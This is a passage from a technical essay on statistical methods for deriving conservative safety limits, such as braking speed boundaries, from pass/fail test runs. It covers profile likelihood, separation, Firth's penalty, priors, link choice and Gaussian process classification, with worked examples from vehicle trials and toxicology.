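A conservative speed limit needs protection on only one side, so a two-sided interval with 95% coverage overall can give a poor limit if it misses more often on one side than the other. *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* reports simulations of a genetic ratio with 10,000 repeats per setting. Fieller and likelihood-ratio intervals contained the true ratio about 95% of the time and usually missed about equally often on each side. Delta intervals contained it too often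 or too rarely in most settings, and they always missed more often on one side, even with 1,000 or 2,000 subjects.

Fieller's method still assumes that the estimates of b0 and b1 follow a bell curve. A *profile-likelihood* limit drops that assumption. For each candidate speed s, the assessor forces the curve through p0 at s by setting b0 = logit p0 − b1s, then refits b1, the only free coefficient. The speed s remains a plausible boundary if the forced curve fits almost as well as the best curve, meaning that twice the drop in ln L is at most 2.71 for a one-sided 95% limit. The conservative limit is the lowest plausible speed. If ln L were exactly parabolic around its peak, this limit would match Fieller's.

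With realistic amounts of data, the region of plausible coefficients is often not a symmetric ellipse. In a crack-inspection example with 92 results in *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, it is clearly lopsided. Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022) compared four kinds of limit on simulated inspections in *Confidence Interval Comparisons For Probability of Detection On Hit/Miss Data*, and noted that samples are commonly too small for the bell-curve approximation that Air Force studies usually rely on. Drug researchers have a similar method, which *Point and interval estimation of the target dose using weighted regression modelling* (2020) attributes to Baayen and Hougaard. It computes profile-likelihood bounds on the effect at a grid of doses, then finds where those bounds reach the target effect.

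To find a *bootstrap* limit, the computer draws a new set of runs at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, fits a curve to them and records the boundary. It does this several thousand times, and the assessor takes as the limit the value that 5% of the recorded boundaries fall below. A parametric bootstrap instead keeps the test speeds and generates new pass or fail labels from the fitted curve. If the refitted coefficients are normally distributed with the variances of the invented example, the 5% point is again 15.3 km/h. In that case, the bootstrap corrects the delta method's error without a formula for the variance.

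The bootstrap works badly when failures are few. In 20 runs with 4 failures, about 1.2% of the resampled sets contain no failures, and others are separable, so the curve's coefficients have no finite estimates. Leaving those sets out changes the distribution from which the assessor takes the 5% point. *SLOE* (2021), a study of logistic regression with many features, found that bootstrap intervals for the model's predictions missed their stated coverage. It also had to leave out separable resamples when examining the size of the bootstrap estimates, because those estimates were infinite.

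For a single speed boundary, profile likelihood is the best default of the four. Fieller's method is a good check that takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The delta method is acceptable near the middle of the curve but not for setting a limit at 1%. All four methods assume independent runs unless the assessor accounts for clustering in the variances or resamples whole clusters.

### Adding load and other conditions

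Speed is rarely the only condition that matters. Let m be the car's extra load in hundreds of kilograms. A model with an interaction is

logit p = b0 + b1v + b2m + b3vm.

The last term lets load change the effect of speed. A heavily loaded car may need much more distance to stop from high speed but only a little more from walking pace. For each load, the boundary speed is

v = (logit p0 − b0 − b2m) / (b1 + b3m).

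If b2 is 0.2 and b3 is zero, the 1% boundary is a straight line in the plane of speed and load. It falls by 1.7 km/h per 100 kg, from 36.7 km/h with no load to 30.0 km/h with 400 kg. If b3 is 0.01 instead, the boundary is a curve that reaches 22.5 km/h at 400 kg. A third measured condition would turn the boundary into a surface.

The confidence limits extend in the same way. At a fixed load, b0 + b2m replaces the intercept and b1 + b3m replaces the slope, and the assessor computes their variances from the full covariance matrix. RDocumentation's *investr*, a manual for inverse-estimation software, gives a worked example with budworms, where the two factors are dose and sex. For females, the estimated log dose that kills a quarter of the insects is 2.23, with a 95% delta interval from 1.74 to 2.72.

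Some conditions, such as the type of object in the road, have no natural order. The usual solution is to give every type but one its own yes-or-no variable, with the remaining type as the baseline. Numbering the types 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying by a single coefficient would force the third type to have three times the effect of the first.

The assessor can decide whether to keep the interaction by fitting the model with and without it and comparing the *deviances*. With pass or fail labels from single runs, the deviance is −2 ln L. If b3 is zero, adding it lowers the deviance by more than 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples. But a smaller drop isn't evidence that there is no interaction, and leaving out a real one could make the limit for heavy loads too high. Rodríguez also warns that one model's deviance can't be used to test whether the model fits when the data are single zero-or-one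 labels. A small deviance therefore doesn't prove that the curve has the right shape.

### Choosing the limit after seeing the results

The upper band used to set the 15.3 km/h limit is *pointwise*. At any one speed the assessor fixes in advance, it lies above the true failure probability in at least 95% of campaigns. A *simultaneous* band lies above the true curve at every speed at once in at least 95% of campaigns, so it has to be wider.

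For one rising curve and one tolerance fixed in advance, an operating limit doesn't need the wider band, even though the limit depends on the data. Suppose the true boundary is 30 km/h. The procedure can give a higher limit only if the upper band at 30 km/h falls below the tolerance. The boundary is unknown, but it is a fixed speed, so a pointwise band makes this error at most 5% of the time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* (2020) uses a similar rule to choose how long a treatment should last. The rule selects the shortest duration for which the upper confidence limit on the difference in outcome from the longest duration is below a set margin.

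This argument fails if the assessor also chooses the tolerance after seeing the results. Someone who finds that a 1% tolerance allows only 15.3 km/h may be tempted to switch to 10%, which allows 46.5 km/h. The argument also fails when the assessor publishes a whole region of speeds and loads as safe, because that claim is wrong if any part of the region is unsafe, which gives it many chances of error.

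Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman (2022), in *Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals*, prove that a simultaneous band solves both problems. If the band lies above the true failure curve everywhere, any condition at which the band is below 1% also has a true failure probability below 1%. The same is true for any other tolerance, so an assessor can try as many tolerances as they like and choose an operating point from any of the resulting regions, with one confidence level for all the claims together. Conditions don't have to form a continuous scale. In one example, Ren and colleagues estimate hospital patients' risk of a severe outcome from age, COVID status and whether they took statins, and mark the ages at which the risk exceeds various thresholds. They build such bands for regression models by bootstrapping and provide the code.

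This protection greatly lowers the allowable speed at small tolerances. For the invented car, a one-sided band valid at every speed from 0 to 100 km/h needs a margin of about 2.19 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for the pointwise band. The table shows the resulting speeds in km/h at 95% confidence. "None" means the calculation gives a speed below zero.

| Tolerance | Estimated boundary | Delta limit | Pointwise limit | Simultaneous limit |
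|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| 10% | 56.7 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 40.7 |
| 1% | 36.7 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 17.4 | none | none | none |

At a tolerance of 1%, the simultaneous limit is slower than walking pace. An assessor who expects to need a 1% tolerance would do better to commit to it before the tests and use the pointwise limit.

A simultaneous band assumes that the form of the curve is correct, so it doesn't account for trying several models. One example in *MIL-HDBK-1823A* estimates the crack size that inspectors find with 90% probability, at 95% confidence. ASTM (2023), a standard for the same kind of data, defines this quantity as a one-sided upper confidence bound. The result is 0.197 inches if the model uses crack size and 0.211 inches if it uses the logarithm of size. The handbook warns users not to try such options and pick the one that gives the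 best result. For braking tests, the assessor should fix the link and the form of the speed term along with the tolerance. If the assessor chose each run in response to earlier results, the band may also need a different construction.

### The Joint Research Centre's braking trial

Cellina and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran their braking trial in March 2026. The emergency-braking tests with a stationary target included 23 runs under standard conditions at 25 to 80 km/h, 7 with one car and 16 with the other. The team tested each speed above 70 km/h only once, so they limited the regression to runs at or below 70 km/h, which left 20 runs and 4 failures.

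The 3.9% rise in the odds of failure per km/h was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.039, 95% interval 0.941 to 1.147, p = 0.450). A likelihood-ratio test gave a similar p-value of 0.439. According to Annis, in *Influence of sample characteristics on probability of detection curves*, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* recommends at least 60 targets for inspections with yes-or-no results, so 20 runs would be a small sample by that standard. The team also stopped testing when a system became unstable, to protect the cars and drivers, which left few runs at the speeds where failures were probably most common.

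This fit cannot give an assessor a conservative speed limit for a 1% failure probability, because the upper confidence band never comes near 1%. An odds ratio of 1.039 corresponds to a slope of 0.038 per km/h, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.05. For each km/h below the tested speeds, the estimated linear predictor falls by 0.038, but far from the data the one-sided 95% margin grows by 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.083. The upper band therefore rises again at low speeds. A rough reconstruction from the published figures puts its lowest point at a failure probability of about 35%.

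In Fieller's terms, the data can't rule out a zero slope. If the slope is zero, the car fails equally often at every speed, about 20% of the time in these runs. No speed is then low enough to meet a 1% tolerance, so no valid procedure can guarantee one. If the slope were negative, the boundary formula would give a minimum safe speed instead of a maximum. The delta method doesn't reveal this problem, because it divides by the estimated slope and returns a finite interval however uncertain the slope is.

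Even the best estimate gives no useful 1% boundary. A fitted logistic curve predicts as many failures as occurred, so its average over the test runs matches the observed failure rate of 20%. It must therefore equal 20% somewhere in the tested range, at 70 km/h or below. With a slope of 0.038, speed must drop by 84 km/h for the failure probability to fall from 20% to 1%. This puts the estimated 1% boundary at −14 km/h or lower. The curve also gives a parked car at least a 1.7% chance of failing to stop, which is absurd and conflicts with the absence of failures below 40 km/h. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would produce a usable boundary only if they also showed a steeper slope or a different shape of curve.

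Cellina and colleagues also multiplied the failure curve by published injury risks, assuming that a car that fails to brake hits the target at its approach speed. They present the result as only indicative. The assumption is reasonable for a car like the BMW in NHTSA's tests, which barely slowed in its failed runs, but it overstates the impact speed of one like the Ford, which had lost most of its speed before impact.

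### What an uneven approach does to the boundary

Speed predicted failure poorly in the trial, but the steadiness of the driver's approach predicted it better. To measure steadiness in each run, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the car's speed by its mean over the stretch from 100 to 20 metres before the target. This ratio averaged 0.028 in 7 successful runs and 0.163 in 5 failed ones, which at 50 km/h correspond to standard deviations of about 1.4 and 8 km/h. The difference between the averages was 0.135 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.236, p = 0.021).

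The researchers suggest that the systems may not have braked because they took changes in speed as a sign that the driver was in control. This is plausible, because such systems can also hold back when the driver steers. The problem did not appear when adaptive cruise control held the speed, and the cars stopped in almost every standard run. But 12 runs aren't enough to show that uneven driving caused the failures. The comparison also includes five failures and the regression only four, so they didn't use the same runs. The researchers pooled the data from the two cars, so a difference between the cars could explain part of either result.

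If steadiness does matter, a boundary that depends only on speed is an average over steady and uneven approaches. Suppose the invented car's coefficients describe steady approaches, and an uneven approach adds 3 to the linear predictor. The 1% boundary is then 36.7 km/h for steady approaches and 11.7 km/h for uneven ones. If one approach in ten is uneven, the combined failure rate reaches 1% at about 28 km/h, where uneven approaches fail almost 7% of the time. If half are uneven, the same car reaches 1% at about 17 km/h. A test team with very steady drivers would find a higher limit than ordinary drivers could safely use, and the confidence interval would not account for the difference.

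Omitting steadiness can also distort the estimated effect of speed. If drivers in a trial held their speed less steadily on fast runs, the model would attribute failures caused by unevenness to speed, and the curve would be too steep. If they held it less steadily on slow runs, the extra failures at low speed would flatten the curve and could hide a real effect of speed. Even if unevenness is equally common at all speeds, combining steady and uneven approaches flattens the curve. In the half-and-half example, the slope at the middle of the combined curve is 0.07, compared with 0.12 at the middle of each separate curve.

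An assessor who has measured steadiness can add it to the model and report a boundary for each level of steadiness, but four or five failures are too few to estimate two effects reliably. The assessor can instead use a driving robot to hold the speed constant, though the limit then applies only to steady approaches.

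## Few failures, clean splits and very small risks

Holding the speed constant doesn't help if the runs contain too few failures to fit a curve. Suppose a car makes one run at each of six speeds, passing at 30, 40 and 50 km/h and failing at 60, 70 and 80. Ordinary logistic regression has no solution for these results, because speed separates the passes from the failures perfectly.

### Why the estimates run away

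Take a logistic curve that crosses 50% at 55 km/h, halfway between the last pass and the first failure. The steeper it is, the more probable it makes the six results:

| Slope per km/h | Probability of the six results | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 98.7% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 21 |

When passes and failures split cleanly, a steeper curve always gives the observed results a higher probability, which approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no finite slope fits best. Heinze and Schemper (2002), in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression*, describe this as a likelihood that converges while at least one estimate goes to infinity. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, show that when only one test condition varies, the curve's midpoint can lie anywhere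 between the last pass and the first failure.

At least one estimate is infinite if and only if the data are separated, either completely or quasi-completely. Albert and Anderson gave this general result in 1984, and Kosmidis and Firth (2018) restate it in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. Separation is *complete* if some weighted sum of the conditions, such as speed minus 55 here, is positive for every failure and negative for every pass. It is *quasi-complete* if the sum can also be zero for some runs, as when the car both passes and fails at the dividing speed.

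Software stops after some number of steps and prints its current estimate. If it stopped at a slope of 2, the usual 95% interval would run from −39 to 43 and the p-value would be 0.92. A reader could conclude that speed has no effect on failure.

*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) shows how easy this is to miss. In a survey about trips to a Texas lake, everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited. R's standard routine gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98, a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, with no warning. With a different link function, it gave warnings, but the coefficient of 0.72 and standard error of 0.08 looked normal. By default, Stata drops the separating variable and the observations it predicts perfectly. An assessor who used Stata to compare obstacle types could lose all the runs with an obstacle the car never hit.

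If speed is the only variable, sorting the runs by speed reveals any clean split between passes and failures. A split that depends on speed, load and light together may be hard to see, so Rusch and colleagues recommend checking for one routinely. Two R packages, detectseparation and their own divoRce, use linear programming to search for a weighted sum of the variables that separates passes from failures.

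Small samples often produce a clean split, or complete separation. In simulations for dose-finding trials, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of samples of 49 subjects, 3% of samples of 98 and none of the samples of 490. In a six-run test, the invented car from the braking example, whose true failure probability is 50% at 75 km/h and 1% at 36.7 km/h, would produce a clean split about 55% of the time and no failures another 18% of the time. Clean splits are this common even though the car's curve isn't especially steep, so they are poor evidence of a sharp boundary.

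### Firth's penalty

Firth proposed a correction in 1993 to reduce the bias of estimates from small samples, and Heinze and Schemper recommended it for separated data. Instead of ln L, the software maximises

ln L + ½ ln |I|,

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix. As the slope grows, the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, the weights p(1 − p) vanish and the determinant falls to zero. The penalty eventually outweighs the gain in fit, and Kosmidis and Firth prove that the resulting estimates are always finite, for the logit, the probit and several other links.

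*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) explains the penalty as adding imaginary runs to the data. Each real run gains one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure under the same conditions, both with weight h_i/2, where h_i measures the real run's leverage on the fit. The h_i add up to the number of coefficients, so a curve with two coefficients gains the equivalent of one pass and one failure in total. For the six braking runs, the penalised slope is 0.113 per km/h and the estimated 1% boundary is 14.3 km/h.

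The confidence limit should also be computed from the penalised likelihood. Heinze and Schemper often prefer profile limits computed this way to limits based on standard errors. For the six runs, a curve with a slope of only 0.015 is plausible at 95% confidence, and it puts the 1% boundary at −251 km/h. Every speed is therefore above the profile limit, which is reasonable given only six runs.

Finite estimates have two drawbacks. Kosmidis and Firth point out that Wald and profile intervals both fail to cover the true coefficient if it is large enough, whatever their nominal confidence. The imaginary runs also pull every prediction towards 50%. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, 5 of 100 subjects in one group have the event and 1 of 5 in another. Firth's method raises the estimates from 5% to 5.4% and from 20% to 25%. Puhr and colleagues offer two corrections that bring the average prediction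 back to the observed rate, but an assessor who wants a cautious limit may prefer the overestimate.

When failures are very rare, Firth's method can reverse a comparison. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) uses data on pairs of countries, with 62 wars in 454,814 observations of pairs that were not both nuclear powers and none in 805 observations of pairs that were. Firth's method adds half an observation to each cell of the table of war by nuclear status, which makes nuclear pairs appear about 4.5 times as likely to go to war as other pairs. Similarly, a new obstacle type with few tests and no collisions could appear more dangerous than a familiar one that the car has sometimes hit.

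### Six runs under two priors

A Bayesian analysis replaces the automatic penalty with a stated prior on the coefficients. Puhr and colleagues describe two common defaults. Gelman and colleagues proposed a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The assessor first rescales speed to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then sets the prior's scale to 2.5 for the speed coefficient and 10 for the intercept. Greenland and Mansournia prefer a log-F(1,1) prior, which multiplies the likelihood by e^(β/2) / (1 + e^β) for each coefficient β except the intercept. With this prior, the assessor should choose a unit of speed that is meaningful in context.

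The most probable curves for the six runs are as follows, with Firth's for comparison:

| Method | Slope per km/h | Estimated 1% boundary (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy prior | 0.094 | 5.9 |
| Firth's penalty | 0.113 | 14.3 |
| Log-F prior, speed in units of 10 km/h | 0.214 | 33.5 |
| Log-F prior, speed in units of 1 km/h | 0.791 | 49.2 |

All four curves use the same six results and cross 50% at 55 km/h. Their boundaries range from near walking pace to just below the last pass, entirely because of the prior. Changing the unit moves the boundary by 16 km/h.

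An assessor can judge whether a prior is sensible by working out what it implies about cars. With speed in units of 1 km/h, the log-F prior gives a 39% chance that each extra km/h changes the odds of failure more than tenfold, up or down, which is implausible for braking. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, recommends this kind of check, and found that Firth's automatic penalty often gave narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors. The assessor has to do the check before the analysis, because trying priors until the boundary looks reasonable amounts to choosing the boundary.

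More computing won't remove the dependence on the prior. In a technical appendix, Rainey proves that under separation the posterior for very large coefficients is proportional to the prior, because the likelihood is flat there. A Cauchy prior can then leave so much weight on enormous slopes that the average slope doesn't exist. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, prove that this happens when the zero point of a single variable separates the passes from the failures. Centring the six speeds at 55 km/h puts zero at such a point. The software would still print an average from its simulated draws, but it would be meaningless. Ghosh and colleagues found that priors with lighter tails, such as the normal, gave more reasonable coefficients.

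### Reporting only the bracket

The assessor can also report, without fitting a curve, that the result changed between 50 and 60 km/h, as Bulat and colleagues do when an agent's results split cleanly. This describes only what was observed and needs no prior. But the range has no stated confidence level for any small tolerated failure probability, and its lower end is not a safe speed. When the invented car produces a clean split in the six-run test, its highest passing speed is nearly always at least 40 km/h, and usually 70, although its true 1% boundary is 36.7 km/h.

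The best remedy is more runs, especially in and around the bracket, until passes and failures overlap. Vågerö and Sundberg examined tests with three doses at which 10%, 50% and 90% of subjects respond. The chance of an infinite slope estimate was 12% with 10 subjects per dose and 1.5% with 20. When the estimates were finite, the usual intervals for the 50% point performed well even in small samples, but this result doesn't cover a boundary at 1%. They also warn that a prior can make the estimate finite while hiding the lack of information that made it infinite.

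### No failures at all

Suppose instead that a car makes 20 runs at each of 30, 40 and 50 km/h and passes them all. The likelihood is highest for a curve that puts the probability of failure at zero at every speed, and the runs contain no information about how failure depends on speed. Vågerö and Sundberg conclude that such an experiment needs more test points in the direction where responses (here, failures) should appear, which in this case means higher speeds.

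Firth's method still returns a curve, but for these 60 runs it is flat, with a failure probability of 1 in 62, or 1.6%, at every speed. This estimate comes entirely from the single imaginary failure. An assessor who trusted the curve and tolerated a failure probability of 2% would accept the car at 150 km/h.

Monotonicity is a better basis. If failure never becomes less likely as speed rises, all 60 runs count at 30 km/h, 40 count at 40 km/h and 20 count at 50 km/h. The 95% upper limits on the probability of failure are then 4.9%, 7.2% and 13.9% respectively. Above 50 km/h, the upper limit is 100%.

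Assuming a logistic curve as well as monotonicity hardly helps. The logistic family includes a flat curve and one that rises steeply just before 50 km/h, so the limits at 30 and 50 km/h stay the same. Only the limit at 40 km/h falls, from 7.2% to 4.9%, and that gain comes entirely from the assumed shape. Without monotonicity, the curve could also slope downwards, and the limit at 30 km/h would return to 13.9%.

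### Where the curve's tail decides

Failures that overlap with passes make the middle of the curve estimable, but a small tolerance lies far from the middle. A probit curve replaces the invented car's logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution, and dividing the linear predictor by 1.702 makes the two nearly coincide. They never differ by more than about one percentage point. The boundaries they imply, in km/h, are:

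| Tolerance | Logit | Probit | Equal-weight average of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.7 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 1% | 36.7 | 42.0 | 39.5 |
| 0.1% | 17.4 | 31.2 | 22.7 |
| 0.01% | none | 22.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.001% | none | 14.5 | none |

At a tolerance of 10%, the choice of link doesn't matter. At one failure in 100,000 runs, the probit link allows 14.5 km/h and the logit link allows no positive speed. This difference exists even when the coefficients are known, so a confidence limit computed within either model doesn't account for it. Estimating a safe speed for a tolerance far below any failure rate the tests could reveal requires extrapolation, and the result depends on the link, which many analysts leave at their software's default.

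Even 600 runs would barely distinguish the logit from the probit. Suppose the logit is correct and the assessor makes 100 runs at each of the six speeds from 30 to 80 km/h. The log-likelihood of the logit curve would exceed that of the probit curve by only 0.9 on average, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Refitting the probit to the data would make the difference even smaller. If the probit were correct instead, and the assessor tested only at 36.7 km/h, where the failure probability is 1% under the logit and 0.35% under the probit, it would take just over 1,000 runs to have a good chance of rejecting the 1% figure.

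Goodness-of-fit tests are no more sensitive. A typical test groups runs with similar predicted failure probabilities and compares the predicted and actual number of failures in each group. It can detect a large error within the tested range, such as 12 failures where the curve predicts two, or a contact rate that rises and then falls. But it can't detect an error where the curve predicts almost no failures and almost none occurred.

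Suppose a car fails to recognise the target in 0.5% of runs at every speed, in addition to its speed-related failures. There is about a 61% chance that it would show no such failure in 100 slow runs. The fitted curve would then pass the test and give a boundary for a tolerance of 0.1%, although no speed meets it. The BMW in NHTSA's tests hit the target once at 10 km/h, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

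Separated data pass checks of fit even more easily. In an eight-observation example in UCLA's *What is complete or quasi complete separation in logistic regression*, adding the predictors reduces the deviance from 11.09 to 0.005, a nearly perfect fit. SAS correctly warns that the model's validity is questionable. SAS also notes that such a model may classify accurately outside the gap between events and non-events, but the data don't determine the model's shape inside the gap.

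### How toxicologists set a benchmark dose

Toxicologists used to take as harmless the highest tested dose whose effect did not differ statistically from that in untreated animals. This is like taking the fastest speed tested without a failure as the safe limit, and it has similar faults. *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method depends on arbitrary dose spacing and does not estimate the risk.

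The *benchmark dose* (BMD) replaces it with a point on a fitted curve. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the dose at which

(p(BMD) − p(0)) / (1 − p(0)) = BMR,

where p(0) is the response rate without the chemical and BMR, the benchmark response, is the chosen extra risk. The lower confidence or credible bound on this dose, the BMDL, plays the same role as a conservative speed limit.

Analysts at first fitted several curves, selected one and computed the bound as if they had known in advance that it was the right one. Aerts and colleagues say this could make the bounds overly optimistic. The European Food Safety Authority has recommended model averaging since 2017 and a Bayesian form of it since 2022. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) describes the Bayesian form. The software fits each candidate curve and obtains a probability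 distribution for the benchmark dose. It then combines these distributions into a mixture, weighting each by how probable its model is given the data and the priors. The 5% point of the mixture is the BMDL.

Aerts and colleagues tested this in simulations based on a study of bisphenol A. The interval's upper bound was less than 50 times its lower bound in 83% of Bayesian analyses, compared with 3% of analyses using the older averaging method. These percentages measure how narrow the intervals are, not how often they contain the true dose, and some of the precision comes from the priors.

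For a braking assessor, averaging is better than relying on one link, but it adds no information about the tail. If the data barely distinguish the logit from the probit, the weights stay close to their starting values. The last column of the table shows the result of equal weights. At small tolerances, the more pessimistic curve dominates the averaged failure probability, which is usefully cautious. Averaging doesn't correct an error that every candidate shares. For example, neither link alone allows for recognition failures that occur at all speeds.

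Benchmark-dose models include such a background rate, p(0), but the benchmark dose is defined only by the risk above that rate. With a background failure rate of 0.5% and a BMR of 1%, the total failure probability at the benchmark would be 1.5%. A braking assessor whose tolerance covers all failures would have to set the limit on the total probability, p.

Toxicologists also avoid much of the extrapolation. They commonly set the BMR for yes-or-no outcomes at 10%, where plausible curves still agree, and divide the BMDL by a safety factor, often 100, to obtain an acceptable human intake. A braking assessor could estimate the speed at which 10% of tests fail quite reliably, but has no established factor for converting it into the speed at which 0.001% fail.

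## Boundaries without an assumed curve

More runs narrow the confidence band around the best-fitting logistic curve, but if the true failure curve has a different shape, the band narrows around the wrong values. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, observed this in a simulated emergency-braking system.

Their car approaches a stationary red Toyota Prius and brakes only when the neural network YOLO11 detects it. To learn how detection depends on distance, they drove 500 runs in the CARLA simulator at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m away, and collected 181,000 data points. They sorted the distances into bins and gave each bin an interval for its detection probability. A program called a model checker then combined these intervals with the car's dynamics to get an interval for the probability of avoiding a collision.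 As a check, they drove another 500 runs with the braking system on, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the collision probability.

When the bins' intervals came from logistic regression, the safety interval was invalid at small bin widths. Wide bins hid the error, presumably because the curve changes more across a wide bin, which widens the interval. In a synthetic test whose true detection curve was logistic, the same method was almost exact. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that the regression's intervals reflect only uncertainty about the coefficients of a logistic curve and don't account for the possibility that the true curve has another shape.

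Their own method starts with an exact binomial interval for each bin, dividing Δ among the bins. This interval covers only the average detection probability in the bin, which can be higher than the probability at its far edge. They therefore extend the interval at both ends by the amount a fitted logistic curve changes across the bin. In the synthetic test, the detection probability falls from 56% to 44% across a 5 m bin centred on 35 m, so each end moves by about 12 percentage points. The resulting safety intervals contained the true value at every bin width in both tests. Without the extension, they contained it only when the bins were small.

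This method still uses a logistic curve but relies on it less. The proof assumes that the true probability varies within a bin by no more than the fitted curve does, and a network that fails to detect the Prius at one particular distance would violate that assumption. The binomial intervals also treat the data points as independent. Each run supplied about 362 points, so a 5 m bin contains eight or nine consecutive points from every run, and these probably tend to have the same outcome.

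### Gaussian process classification

A *Gaussian process* replaces the single curve shape with a large family of smooth curves. The assessor assumes an unobserved function f(x), the *latent function*, which plays the part of the linear predictor but can bend. Before any tests, its values at any set of conditions follow a joint normal distribution, usually with a mean of zero. A *kernel* gives the covariance between the values at two conditions. The most common one is the squared-exponential kernel:

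k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here s controls how widely f varies, and the *length scale* ℓ controls how quickly it can change. The correlation between values of f is 0.61 at points one length scale apart and 0.01 at points three length scales apart.

The logit link then converts f(x) into a failure probability, as in logistic regression.

Bayes' rule updates the distribution of f by favouring curves that make the recorded passes and failures more probable. Because the labels are zeros and ones, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) isn't normal and has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation is a common solution. It finds the most probable values of f at the tested conditions and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature at that peak. The curvature depends on the same weights, p(1 − p), as in logistic regression.

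From the approximate posterior, the software calculates the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of f at any condition, tested or not. The upper 95% credible limit on the failure probability is

1 / (1 + e^−(μ(x) + 1.645σ(x))).

The *safe set* contains every condition at which this upper limit is at or below the tolerance p0. The limit is pointwise, so a claim about the whole set at once needs a multiplier larger than 1.645. The limit is also Bayesian, and its 95% probability depends on the kernel describing failure curves well.

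### The kernel as the new assumption

Suppose a car makes 1,000 runs at 50 km/h without a failure and no runs at any other speed. With s set to 3, the Laplace approximation gives f(50) a mean of −7.14 and a standard deviation of 1.05. The upper limit at 50 km/h is then 0.45%, compared with 0.30% from the exact binomial formula, so the approximation is on the cautious side here. At other speeds, the answer depends on the length scale:

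| Length scale (km/h) | Safe set at a 1% tolerance (km/h) | Upper limit at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9 to 53.1 | 43% |
| 20 | 43.9 to 56.1 | 2.9% |
| 40 | 37.7 to 62.3 | 0.8% |

All 1,000 runs were at one speed, so they contain no information about how quickly the failure probability changes with speed. The differences between the rows come entirely from the kernel, which now acts as the assumed curve. Software can estimate the length scale from pass or fail results at many speeds, but those results contain little information about it when failures are rare.

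A Gaussian process is conservative where it has no data. Far from any test, f returns to its mean of zero, which means a failure probability of 50%, so untested regions stay outside the safe set, whereas a logistic curve would extrapolate into them. But the safe set in this example also excludes 30 km/h, because the kernel doesn't include the fact that a slower car needs less distance to stop.

One length scale may also be wrong for part of the range. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that cuts in ahead of the tested one. The difference between cutting in 10 and 8 seconds ahead may hardly matter, while the difference between 3 seconds and 1 second can be large. Most kernels treat both pairs as equally similar, and the uncertainty they produce depends mainly on the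 distance to the nearest tests.

### What boundary searches find and miss

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) made early use of Gaussian process classification on vehicles in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*. They simulated a radar-equipped car approaching the slow tail of a traffic jam in a bend. They varied the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the jam's speed (5 to 20 km/h) and the radar's viewing angle (10 to 25 degrees), and recorded whether the car collided. They used the classifier to estimate a boundary between collisions and safe outcomes.

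The researchers made two data sets of 100 runs and two of 1,000, and held back a tenth of each for checking. With 100 runs, the classifier predicted all ten held-back results correctly in one set and nine of ten in the other. Even ten out of ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The two boundaries based on 100 runs lay up to 4.5 units apart, in a measure that mixes km/h with degrees. With 1,000 runs, the gap fell to 1.25. However, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs.

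Batsch and colleagues left out sensor noise. If a simulation has no randomness, repeating a run gives the same result, so p(x) is either 0 or 1. A predicted probability of 30% then expresses uncertainty about which it is. On a real road, a car can fail in 30% of runs under the same measured conditions, and collecting more data won't reduce that rate. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) makes a related distinction between "horizontal" probability, over the conditions that might occur, and "vertical" probability, over the possible forms of the unknown function. An assessor who reads a classifier's output as a failure rate can confuse the two kinds of probability.

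Winkelmann and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with three other kinds of model on four simulated scenarios with 5 to 20 inputs. The models predicted a continuous measure, such as the smallest time to collision, and classified a run as critical if the predicted value crossed a threshold. In a parking scenario, 10,000 evenly spread runs included only about ten critical ones, and all the models predicted these poorly. Adaptive sampling, which uses the model's predictions to help choose further runs, improved the results more than switching to a better model did.

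Even then, the searches were incomplete. Winkelmann and colleagues set the models to flag 90% of the critical cases. Among the cases flagged by the Gaussian process and both neural models, critical cases were at least 100 times as common as in the scenario overall. To catch the remaining 10%, the models sometimes had to flag so many harmless cases that they did no better than random selection. Those missed cases matter most for a safety boundary, because they are failures in places that the model rates as safe.

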